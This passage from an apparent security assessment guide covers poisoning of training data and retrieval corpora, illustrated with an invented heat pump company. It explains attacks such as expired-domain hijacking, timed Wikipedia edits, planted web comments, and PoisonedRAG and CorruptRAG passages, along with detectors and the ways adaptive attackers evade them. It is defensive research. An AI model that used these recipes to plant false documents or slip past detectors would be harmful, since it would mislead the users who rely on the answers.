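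To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

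These are old measurements of image datasets, and the prices and percentages will have changed. Hashes solve this problem if the publisher supplies one for each item and the download program rejects anything that doesn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. PubFig and FaceScrub, another dataset of faces, already had them, but nearly all the download scripts people used ignored them. An assessor should ask for the download log and see how many items the program rejected. If it rejected none from a list several years old, it probably wasn't checking the hashes.

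Strict hash checks can discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most of the changes were presumably harmless, such as resizing. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more of these images, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass this check.

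Hashes don't suit the heat pump company's weekly crawl, because forum pages are supposed to change. The company can check domain registrations instead. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes such a check for website owners, which blocks content from any domain registered after a chosen date. It cites criminals who re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops. The company would compare each domain's registration date with the day it approved the site. If the registration is newer, the domain has probably lapsed and been bought by somebody else, so the crawler should skip the site until a person has reviewed it. This check misses domains that change owners without lapsing.

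The company has to repeat the check because ownership can change after approval. Maven Central, a large public repository of Java software, lets publishers claim a name by proving that they own the matching domain, but doesn't check again. In April 2026, it had 4,842 names whose link to the domain had broken, with a median age of 3.5 years, according to *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026). The domains' former owners can still publish under those names.

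### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but people who train models on Wikipedia use its published snapshots instead of the live site. An edit that is online when the snapshot program reaches the page stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live site five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

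The snapshot program copied English Wikipedia twice a month, going through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. The researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They combined these predictions with 18 months of data on how quickly editors reversed changes, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

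The 6.5% is a calculation, because the researchers made no edits. Wikipedia would also block anyone who tried to edit millions of articles in a day. The figure is more useful as a rough estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article ends up in a snapshot. An attacker targeting one article can try again at the next snapshot.

The researchers proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that attackers wouldn't know when to edit them. Since editors took about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). They also proposed that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The NSA and its partners recommend both measures, citing this research.

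An assessor who only uses the snapshot can do something similar afterwards with the version history. For each article, they find the version in the snapshot and check whether an editor reversed it within the next few days. If so, they should replace it with the later version. This won't remove subtle edits that nobody noticed.

A company's own crawl can have the same weakness. If the heat pump company's crawler visits the forums every Sunday at 2 a.m., somebody can post false advice at 1:55. A moderator may delete the post that morning, but the assistant will keep using it until the following Sunday. Varying the crawl time helps, and so does indexing only posts that have been online for several days.

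### From a public comment to a training set

An attacker doesn't need to own a domain or edit Wikipedia to put text on the web, because many websites let strangers comment. Most of those comments never reach a training set. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, introduced a method called HalfLife to estimate how many do. It multiplies three probabilities:

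P(included) = P(attacker can post) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers calculated the first factor from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They searched the pages for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4%.

For the second factor, they replaced real comments in copies of these pages with short planted questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. They then ran a standard program that extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter. The planted text remained after extraction 71.9% of the time. They also tested automated comments on a private copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, and never posted on a live site. The comments went through without an account and appeared in the extracted text.

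The third factor covers the filters that the developers of Dolma 3, an open training set, used to clean web pages. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters kept 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of these pages. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters work on whole pages, so a planted comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of the page. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival didn't improve significantly.

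In earlier research, 250 documents in the training set were enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many included, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

The first factor is the least certain, because a page with a comment section may not accept comments from strangers. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. That count can't come from the sample in the main text, since it includes more pages with comments than the sample has pages in total. If the 23% applied to the sample too, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need about 820,000 pages.

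But the calculation also assumes that the attacker picks pages without checking whether they accept comments. Finding comment forms is easy to automate, and an attacker who posted only on pages that have them would need just 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 successful comments, which is the more worrying figure for an assessor.

The other factors depend on one set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter or looser. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' test, this step protected much better against hidden triggers than against propaganda. A backdoor trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, while a plain claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%.

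Poisoned text that stays in the training data doesn't always have much effect on the finished model. In one experiment, researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one brand. The largest model then preferred that brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean chat data, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

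### Why advertisements failed, and how to rank sources

The researchers thought advertisements might also work, since anyone can buy space on thousands of sites through an advertising network. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

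They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them showed the advertisement in a separate frame that the text extraction couldn't read. In the 5.6% with readable text, none of the text came from an advertiser. The attacker can easily place the text, but the second factor is practically zero, so the whole product is too. This doesn't apply to sponsored articles, which the study left out and which sites publish as ordinary text.

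An assessor can use the same product to decide which sources to examine first. These figures for the heat pump company are invented:

| Source | Stranger can place text | Parser keeps it | Filters keep it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to the support address | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Forum posts | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Comments under suppliers' articles | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
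| Suppliers' own pages | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Advertisements on these sites | 1.0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The permission map gives a first estimate of the second column, which the assessor can refine by checking which sites let a new user post. For the next two columns, the assessor adds harmless marked text to saved copies of pages and emails and runs them through a test copy of the indexing software, so there is no need to post test comments on other people's websites. As with repeated attack tests, a few dozen failures don't rule out an occasional success unless there is a technical reason for the failures, as there is with advertisements.

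The factors also show what the company could change. It can't stop strangers from emailing, but it could have staff review each ticket before indexing it. It could also configure the parser to drop comment sections from the suppliers' articles, one of the measures Graf and colleagues suggest to model developers.

The product is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are often free. At 0.11, somebody who comments on ten separate articles has about a 70% chance of getting at least one comment into the index. The ranking also leaves out how much damage a document could do once indexed. Suppliers' pages rank near the bottom of this table, but the assistant gets refrigerant pressures from them, so the assessor should check those 40 domains early.

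## Searching a retrieval corpus for poisoned documents

A poisoned document must rank high enough in the search and then change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They write a separate piece of text to meet each one:

P = S ⊕ I

P is the poisoned passage, and ⊕ means joining two texts end to end. I is a false account of about 30 words that supports the attacker's answer. The attacker generates it with a language model, checks that a model shown only this text gives the wrong answer, and tries again if it doesn't. On average, this took fewer than three attempts.

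S makes the passage rank highly. In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker doesn't have the system's embedding model and uses the question itself as S. In the white-box version, the attacker has the model and uses software to change the words of S to raise the similarity score further.

The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions in Natural Questions, a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages per question. They also planted each part on its own, which shows why the attack needs both:

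| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 100% | 3% |
| False account only (I) | 48% | 69% |
| Both (black-box version) | 96% | 97% |

A false account without a copied question still succeeded 69% of the time, so an assessor who looks only for copied questions could miss this kind of attack.

The 97% success rate comes from conditions that favoured the attack. Planted passages made up nearly all the text the system retrieved, and the success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. The questions all had short factual answers, and the system got only 70% of them right without any attack. The main model was Google's PaLM 2, which is now old, though the success rate was the same with GPT-4.

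### Attacks that need one document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question. PoisonedRAG's black-box version succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on Natural Questions under this limit, depending on the language model. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 85% to 97% of the time with one passage.

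A CorruptRAG passage also starts with the question. It then mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the current one. The genuine passages still reach the model, but the planted passage gives the model a reason to disregard them. This may be why the attack succeeded about as often when the researchers raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted passage as ordinary prose, which lets the passage affect related questions too.

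*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the false update read more like news by having a language model write a passage that acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. One such passage per question succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four models.

But Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, so the planted passages had little competition in the search. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on the largest corpus, which had 9,139 genuine passages. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such stories mislead models than that a search would find them among millions of documents. They didn't test any defences.

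Both attacks resemble documents that honest organisations publish. The heat pump company's corpus probably contains real service bulletins in which a manufacturer withdraws an old pressure limit and gives a new one.

### Text that readers can't see

Looking for hidden text takes little effort. The assessor extracts each file's text with the system's own parser, then turns the pages into images and runs text recognition on them. If words appear in the parser's output but not in the images, a reader can't see them. This finds white text on a white page, as well as text in a tiny font, behind a picture or outside the page margins.

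A second scan looks for invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and the Unicode "tag" characters, which can spell out whole sentences. Many of these characters have ordinary uses. Persian text and some emoji, for example, need zero-width characters. Web pages also contain hidden image descriptions for blind readers. Someone should read the hidden text before deciding that it is hostile.

The length of hidden text is a more useful signal than its share of the document. In a 4,000-word installation manual, a hidden passage of 30 words is only 0.75% of the text, well below RAGShield's 5% threshold. The assessor can instead list every hidden passage longer than a few words.

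This check finds nothing in a corpus poisoned by PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG, because all three work with text that anyone can read.

### Rules and classifiers for single documents

The simplest rule checks whether a passage opens with a copy of a question. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, use such a rule in a filter that runs when a user asks a question. The filter compares the user's question with the first 20 tokens of each retrieved passage and discards the passage if the overlap exceeds 0.8. An assessor could run the same comparison over the whole corpus, using the list of 200 questions that an attacker would care about.

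Whether the rule catches a copied question depends on how overlap is measured. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If a passage opens with an exact copy of a nine-word question and its first 20 words are all distinct, the Jaccard similarity between the question and those 20 words is only 9/20, or 0.45, and the rule misses the copy. Bin Munir and colleagues also compare pairs and triples of words. In this example, 100% of the question's word pairs would appear in the opening.

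Attackers can easily evade the rule by paraphrasing the copied question. When Bin Munir and colleagues did this, the passage ranked nearly as high as before, but the rule caught almost nothing. The rule is also likely to flag legitimate pages, because FAQ pages also put the question first.

Other simple filters did no better against PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is good at spotting gibberish, but a language model wrote most of each planted passage, so the text reads normally. Any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Removing exact duplicates did not change the attack success rate, because the language model worded each false account differently. Searching for words such as "outdated" or "latest" is unlikely to stop CorruptRAG. Zhang and colleagues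 deleted four such words from the attack, one at a time, and it still worked.

Trained classifiers judge the whole text of a passage. PromptGuard, which Meta released in 2024, classifies text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules). DataSentinel trains a detector against injected instructions that are repeatedly adjusted to evade it. Both look mainly for instructions, but a PoisonedRAG passage makes a false statement without telling the model to do anything.

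Zhang and colleagues tested a language model as a detector of poisoned passages. It caught 95% of passages with planted instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Against CorruptRAG, it caught 10% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones, so a passage it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one it did not flag.

### Contradictions between documents

A false answer usually conflicts with a true one somewhere in the corpus. Software can use a natural language inference model to look for such conflicts. The model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

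The assessor can run the search for each of the 200 listed questions and compare the top ten results with each other. That takes 45 comparisons per question, or 9,000 in total. Checking every pair in the corpus isn't practical, since 2.68 million passages make about 3.6 trillion pairs.

Restricting the comparison to passages on the same subject also avoids some false alarms. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, found that a widely used inference model gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to texts that were merely unrelated. They combined contradiction checks with rules for suspicious phrases, odd formatting and passages that differ from the others retrieved. The results depended heavily on how they had altered the documents:

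| Change to the document | Poisoned samples detected |
|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% |
| Added contradicting statement | 53% |
| False qualifiers or hedging | 20% |
| Swapped names or figures | 0% |

Each test had only about 15 poisoned samples, so the 53% represents eight documents, and the true detection rate for swapped names and figures could be as high as 20%. The measured rates may also be too low. The detector checked only the documents that the search retrieved, but the researchers counted every poisoned document it didn't retrieve as missed. The large gap between added instructions and swapped figures still makes sense, because the detector had rules for phrases found in such instructions, while swapping a figure leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

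Even a correct contradiction alert doesn't identify the false document, and using a majority vote to find it is risky. Zhang and colleagues looked at the top five results for 50 ordinary questions and found that most questions had fewer than three passages with the right answer, so five planted passages would easily outnumber the correct ones.

Another way to decide is to compare each passage with what a language model learned in training. In TRIS, a model answers the question without the retrieved passages, and the filter drops passages that strongly contradict that answer unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update. ToxicRAG fabricates this kind of evidence, but nobody seems to have tested the two against each other. The method is also of little use for private facts. If the heat pump company's discount policy wasn't in the model's training data, the model can't be used to check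 whether the maximum is 10% or 40%. A person has to check facts like these against the original source.

### CleanBase: looking for groups of similar documents

An attacker who plants five passages for one question needs all five to resemble that question, so they tend to resemble each other. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this to search a corpus without knowing which questions the attacker chose. Their algorithm has three steps:

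1. Turn each document into an embedding and link it to the k documents with the highest cosine similarity to it. The researchers use k = 10.
2. Take a random half of the links and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. Delete every link whose similarity doesn't exceed τ = μ + zσ, with z = 2.5.
3. Find every group of three or more documents in which each document still has a link to all the others. Flag every document in these groups.

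If the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold is 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.90. If three passages have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92, the algorithm flags all three. If the last figure were 0.88, the algorithm would delete that link, and the three would no longer form a group. When the researchers left out the second step, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of clean documents.

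They tested CleanBase, PromptGuard and DataSentinel on six corpora and nine attacks. These are some of the results:

| | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | |
| Clean documents flagged | 35.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Plain planted instructions missed | 0% | 82.0% | 0% |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG missed | 3.8% | 99.2% | 9.6% |
| White-box PoisonedRAG missed | 9.6% | 98.6% | 72.6% |
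| **Average of six corpora** | | | |
| Clean documents flagged | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG missed | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
| White-box PoisonedRAG missed | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |

CleanBase has the best balance of errors overall, but it missed nearly three quarters of the white-box passages on Natural Questions. The white-box attack adjusts each passage separately to match the question, which makes the passages less similar to each other. Deleting the passages CleanBase flagged cut the black-box attack's success rate from 88% to 12%, but the white-box attack's only from 91% to 73%. PromptGuard missed far fewer white-box passages on this corpus because it flagged more than a third of all passages.

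CleanBase is also fast. It scanned a corpus of 57,638 financial documents in one minute, compared with 13 minutes for PromptGuard and 614 for DataSentinel. At that speed, DataSentinel would need about 20 days to scan Natural Questions. The researchers tested DataSentinel on only 5,000 clean documents from each of the three largest corpora, so its false positive rates for those corpora are estimates.

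The choice of embedding model can make CleanBase miss most poisoned passages. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the black-box passages with Contriever-msmarco, the embedding model used for the figures above, but 92.6% with ANCE, another common model. An assessor should therefore plant some groups of test passages in a copy of the corpus and check that CleanBase finds them before relying on a clean result.

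Jin and colleagues also prove upper bounds on both error rates, but the bound on false positives is of little use for a corpus this large. It depends on p, the chance that two unrelated documents have a similarity above the threshold. For a corpus the size of Natural Questions with 500 poisoned documents, the bound is about 1% if p is one in a million. If p is three in a million, the bound exceeds 100%, so any false positive rate would satisfy it. The proof also assumes that similarities are independent, which is unlikely in a corpus with many documents on the same subject.

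### Attackers who adapt, and lone documents

An attacker who knows about CleanBase can make the planted passages less alike. Jin and colleagues tried this by having a language model reword the black-box passages as differently as possible. CleanBase then missed 41.4% of them on Natural Questions, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time with CleanBase in place.

A white-box attacker can also adjust the passages to resemble the question but not each other. On Natural Questions, CleanBase detected none of these passages, and the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 60% with no defence.

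The researchers reply that evasion weakens the attack. The original white-box attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, so adapting it cut its success rate by a third. But rewording the black-box passages did not weaken that attack on HotpotQA, where its success rate without a defence was 93% before the change and 94% after.

The attacker can also plant only one or two passages, which CleanBase can't detect because they can't form a group of three. According to Jin and colleagues, this too weakens the attack. On the financial corpus, reducing black-box passages from five to two lowered the success rate from 42% to 29%.

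That argument holds for PoisonedRAG, which relies on planting several passages. It is much less convincing for CorruptRAG, which is designed to work with one passage and succeeded at least 84% of the time in all its main tests. Jin and colleagues didn't test CleanBase against CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG, but by definition it misses a lone passage unless that passage happens to closely resemble at least two other documents. CleanBase is therefore useful for finding attackers who plant several similar passages, but a clean result is almost no evidence that an attacker hasn't planted a single one.

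### Why almost all the flags are wrong

The Natural Questions test had about 2.68 million clean documents and 500 poisoned ones, five for each of 100 questions. With a false positive rate of 1.8%, CleanBase flags 2,680,000 × 0.018 = 48,240 clean documents. With a false negative rate of 9.6%, it flags 500 × 0.904 = 452 poisoned ones. The share of flags that are right is

452 / (48,240 + 452) ≈ 0.93%

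The same calculation for all three detectors, again for black-box PoisonedRAG, gives:

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 962,120 | 481 | 0.05% |
| DataSentinel | 18,760 | 4 | 0.02% |
| CleanBase | 48,240 | 452 | 0.93% |

A document picked at random has a 0.019% chance of being poisoned. A document flagged by DataSentinel is barely more likely to be poisoned, while one flagged by CleanBase is about fifty times as likely. But CleanBase flags 48,692 documents, and one reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would need about ten working weeks.

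The problem is smaller in a small corpus, such as the heat pump company's 5,000-page wiki. If CleanBase had the same error rates there and somebody had planted five pages, it would flag about 90 clean pages and four or five poisoned ones. A reviewer could read them all in under an hour.

### Ranking and reviewing the flags

When the list of flagged documents is long, the reviewer should start by putting them back into their groups. Five passages that give the same unusual answer to the same question look suspicious together, even if each looks harmless alone. Judging one group of five also takes less time than judging five separate documents.

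Provenance is probably the best way to rank the groups. A group in which every passage came from new forum accounts within the same week should be near the top, while a group of signed manuals from three different years can be reviewed later. Groups that answer one of the 200 listed questions should also move up, especially if they contradict a source the company trusts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the wrongly flagged documents and 90% of the correctly flagged ones arrived recently from sources that strangers can add to. Reviewing only these leaves 2,412 clean documents and 407 poisoned ones, so about 14% of the documents under review are poisoned. If the groups average five documents, the reviewer has roughly 560 groups to read, which takes a few days. The other 45 poisoned documents are further down the list, so the reviewer can't assume the rest are clean.

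A second detector can also help rank documents. PromptGuard flags 35.9% of clean documents and 96.2% of black-box PoisonedRAG passages. If its errors were independent of CleanBase's, which nobody has shown, the documents that both flagged would include about 17,300 clean ones and 435 poisoned ones, so 2.5% would be poisoned. Even then, the second detector would help much less than provenance does in the example above.

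To decide how far down the list to read, the assessor can plant test groups in the copy of the corpus. If 18 of 20 test groups rank among the first 600, stopping at 600 is reasonable for attacks that resemble the test groups.

### Does it matter if clean documents go?

Jin and colleagues propose a quicker solution of deleting everything that CleanBase flags. They argue that removing clean documents by mistake does little harm, because other documents usually contain the same information.

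In the first of two tests, they asked up to 500 ordinary questions per corpus before and after the deletion. On Natural Questions, the search found a relevant document for 52.2% of the questions both times. This is reassuring about typical questions, but probably few of them depended on the deleted 1.8% of documents.

The second test was meant to address that by using questions written from documents that the detectors had wrongly flagged. But the researchers pooled the mistakes of all three detectors, and PromptGuard made most of them. On Natural Questions, the share of questions for which the search found the source document fell from 94.4% to 92.6% after CleanBase's deletions, a drop of about nine questions in 500. This suggests that CleanBase had kept the source documents for nearly all the questions, so the unchanged quality of the answers is weak evidence about the documents it removed.

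The effect was larger on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, where the share fell from 95.2% to 80.8%. The score for answer quality fell by only one point, from 81.9 to 80.9. But that score is the cosine similarity between the system's answer and a reference answer, which can stay high even when answers get worse. After PromptGuard's deletions on Natural Questions, the search found the source document for only 1.4% of the questions, yet the answers still scored 73.7, down from 83.7. Redundant documents may explain part of this, but an answer with the wrong pressure can also get a high score because most of its words match the reference.

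CleanBase flags a document only if at least two others closely resemble it, so the documents it flags by mistake are more likely to be redundant than those a classifier flags by mistake. But it flags the whole group, so deleting the flagged documents removes all the similar copies at once. If the only three pages on a refrigerant are in the same group, the assistant loses all of them.

The argument is reasonable for Wikipedia, where many articles repeat the same facts, but weak for a company that may have only one page on a safety limit. The heat pump company could remove flagged forum posts from the index immediately, since it loses little if they are harmless, but a person should check each flagged manual before removing it.

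### Changed figures, templates and versions

Someone who changes a figure from 30 to 40 in a genuine manual avoids most of these checks, because the manual contains no hidden text, copied question or instruction, and the edit adds no group of new documents. A contradiction check might find the change if another document gives the right figure, but Giri and colleagues' detector missed all the swapped names and figures in its test. Comparing the manual with a trusted original works much better. If the company has no original, an engineer can list the few dozen values that could hurt somebody if they were wrong, and software can find every passage that mentions one of them.

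CleanBase can also flag legitimate documents. The heat pump company may have manuals for 12 models that differ only in a few numbers, several versions of each manual, and thousands of support replies written from the same template. These would probably form groups of three or more, but this is an inference, because Jin and colleagues used public research collections and didn't test a corpus full of templated documents.

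Templates could also cause the opposite problem, because the threshold depends on the corpus. Suppose half the links in the ticket archive join template replies with a similarity of 0.98, and the other half join ordinary tickets with a similarity of 0.60. The mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the threshold is 0.79 + 2.5 × 0.19 ≈ 1.27. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so CleanBase would delete every link and flag nothing, however many poisoned documents the archive contained. An assessor who gets no flags should check τ before reporting a clean result. Running CleanBase separately on each data store, with only one copy of each template, should make both problems less likely.

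## Testing the running retrieval system with planted documents

The assessor plants false documents in a copy of the system and asks it questions to measure how those documents affect the answers. Searching the corpus can turn up documents that look poisoned, but it can't show how a false document the search missed would change the answers.

### A safe test

No real customer should ever see a planted document, so the test runs on a copy:

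1. Copy the whole system, including the full corpus, the parser, the embedding model, the instructions and any filters. Make sure the copy can't send email, change tickets or write to the live assistant's memory.
2. Choose 50 target questions and 50 control questions. Ask all 100 on the clean copy, five times each, and save the answers.
3. For each target question, write a harmless document with an invented false answer. Mark it with a code that appears nowhere else.
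4. Add the documents by a route that a real attacker could use, such as an email to the copy's support address.
5. Ask all 100 questions again, five times each, starting a new conversation each time. Save the retrieved passages and the complete answers.
6. Delete the documents, update the index and ask the target questions once more. Then search the copy's database, caches, logs and memory for the codes.

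Suppose the heat pump company's customers make warranty claims on Form W2. A planted email could say that they now need Form Q7714, which doesn't exist. The form number can serve as the code, and if the email escaped the test, it would at worst waste somebody's time.

The model is also very unlikely to produce that number by chance. Ordinary wrong answers are less reliable because the system may give them without any planted documents. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. For 17 of them, the system's answer already contained the attacker's chosen answer before anyone had planted documents.

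The copy needs the full corpus because a small sample has fewer genuine passages to compete with the planted ones. Some control questions should be close to the targets, such as questions about other forms, and the rest should be about unrelated subjects. If the answers to the unrelated questions change too, something other than the planted documents has probably changed between the runs.

The assessor runs the questions several times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The assessor should decide beforehand what counts as a changed answer, such as the false form number appearing in at least three of the five runs. Repeated runs or rewordings of one question don't give independent results, so five runs of 50 questions shouldn't be counted as 250 independent results. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, each group of ten questions shared planted passages,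 so the researchers treated the group as one unit when they calculated the uncertainty.

If the assistant still recommends Form Q7714 after the clean-up, the test has also shown that deleting a document doesn't remove it from the system.

### Forty retrievals and thirty changed answers

Suppose the search returns the planted document for 40 of the 50 target questions, and the answer changes for 30 of those 40.

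| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns the planted document | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Answer changes once the document is retrieved | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Answer changes, out of all target questions | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96:

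(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

They are wide because 50 is a small number, and they cover only questions and planted documents like the ones in the test.

The 80% describes the search. To lower it, the company could restrict who can add documents, give trusted sources more weight in the ranking, or keep customer emails out of the index used for warranty questions. The 75% describes what the model does when it receives both the false passage and some genuine ones. The company could lower it by changing the instructions, using a different model, or filtering the passages before they reach the model. Halving either rate would cut the overall figure from 60% to 30%, so the choice depends mostly on which is cheaper.

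The ten questions where the system retrieved the false document but still answered correctly can help with that choice. If the real warranty page was among the retrieved passages for nearly all of these ten but for only a few of the other 30, the company should make sure the search always returns it.

For the 30 changed answers, the assessor can also remove the planted passage from the retrieved set, keep the others in the same order, and run the model again. If the answer changes back, the planted passage caused the change. Dahal and Xiong did this on Natural Questions with five planted passages per question. Of 90 answers that had changed to the attacker's, 87 changed back.

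### Defences that check the retrieved passages

Many published defences run between the search and the answer. They check only the few passages retrieved for one question, which is much less work than checking a whole corpus. The assessor should run the planted-document test with these defences off and on.

ReliabilityRAG compares answers that the model draws from each passage separately. If three genuine passages lead to Form W2 and two planted ones lead to Form Q7714, an inference model marks the contradictions between the answers, and the defence keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, here the three genuine ones. The defence assumes that genuine passages outnumber planted ones, so with three planted passages out of five it would keep the false answer.

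Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested their own simplified version of ReliabilityRAG on five genuine and five planted passages per question. It missed 93.5% of the planted passages and removed 45.8% of the genuine ones. The planted passages all agreed with each other, while many of the genuine ones probably said nothing about the answer. Because the version was simplified and the test broke the defence's main assumption, the results don't show how ReliabilityRAG itself performs against one planted passage.

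TrustRAG first clusters the retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes clusters whose passages are suspiciously similar, much as CleanBase does for a whole corpus. The language model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any conflicts. The clustering works best against an attacker who plants several similar passages, and the comparison, like the one in TRIS, helps little with private facts.

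When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published clustering code on PoisonedRAG's passages, they found that for 86 of 100 questions, all five retrieved passages were planted. The filter removed every retrieved passage for 84 questions. That stops the attack, but the model then has to answer from its training data alone, which won't include the heat pump company's warranty form.

Other defences look for signals inside a model. A reranker is a model that reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a detector trained on the values a reranker computes internally as it scores passages. CEG-RAG decides whether the retrieved set contains poison, locates the suspicious passages and replaces them. It detected more than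 85% of poisoned sets and cut the attack success rate by an average of 89% across three question sets. These results are for one poisoning attack, and a detector trained this way depends on future poison leaving similar signals.

D-SCAN, which Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Context Bites*, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. The researchers found that a model answering from poisoned passages tends to concentrate its attention on them. They measure the concentration as entropy:

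H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

Here wₖ is passage k's share of the attention, adjusted for its length. Five passages with 20% each give an entropy of 1.61. If one passage gets 60% and the others get 10% each, the entropy drops to 1.23. A simple classifier combines the entropy with related figures.

Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN by replacing two of five genuine passages with planted ones. Its AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 on three question sets. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned case higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But Kumar and Sahaym report that the planted passages had 119 to 162 words while every clean one had 100, and that word count alone reached an AUC of 0.999. The test therefore can't show how well D-SCAN would do on passages of equal length. The questions also needed facts from several articles. If an ordinary question could be answered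 from one page, a model might well concentrate on that page without any attack.

D-SCAN needs the attention weights of the model that writes the answers, which the heat pump company can't get from a model it rents. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a separate open model. It measures how much each passage shifts that model's internal numbers and removes the passages whose shifts differ from the majority's. Quan, Gao and colleagues prove that this leaves only clean passages if planted ones make up fewer than half of those retrieved and their shifts differ clearly from those of genuine passages. The first condition fails if an attacker plants all five retrieved passages.

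### The 2025 benchmark

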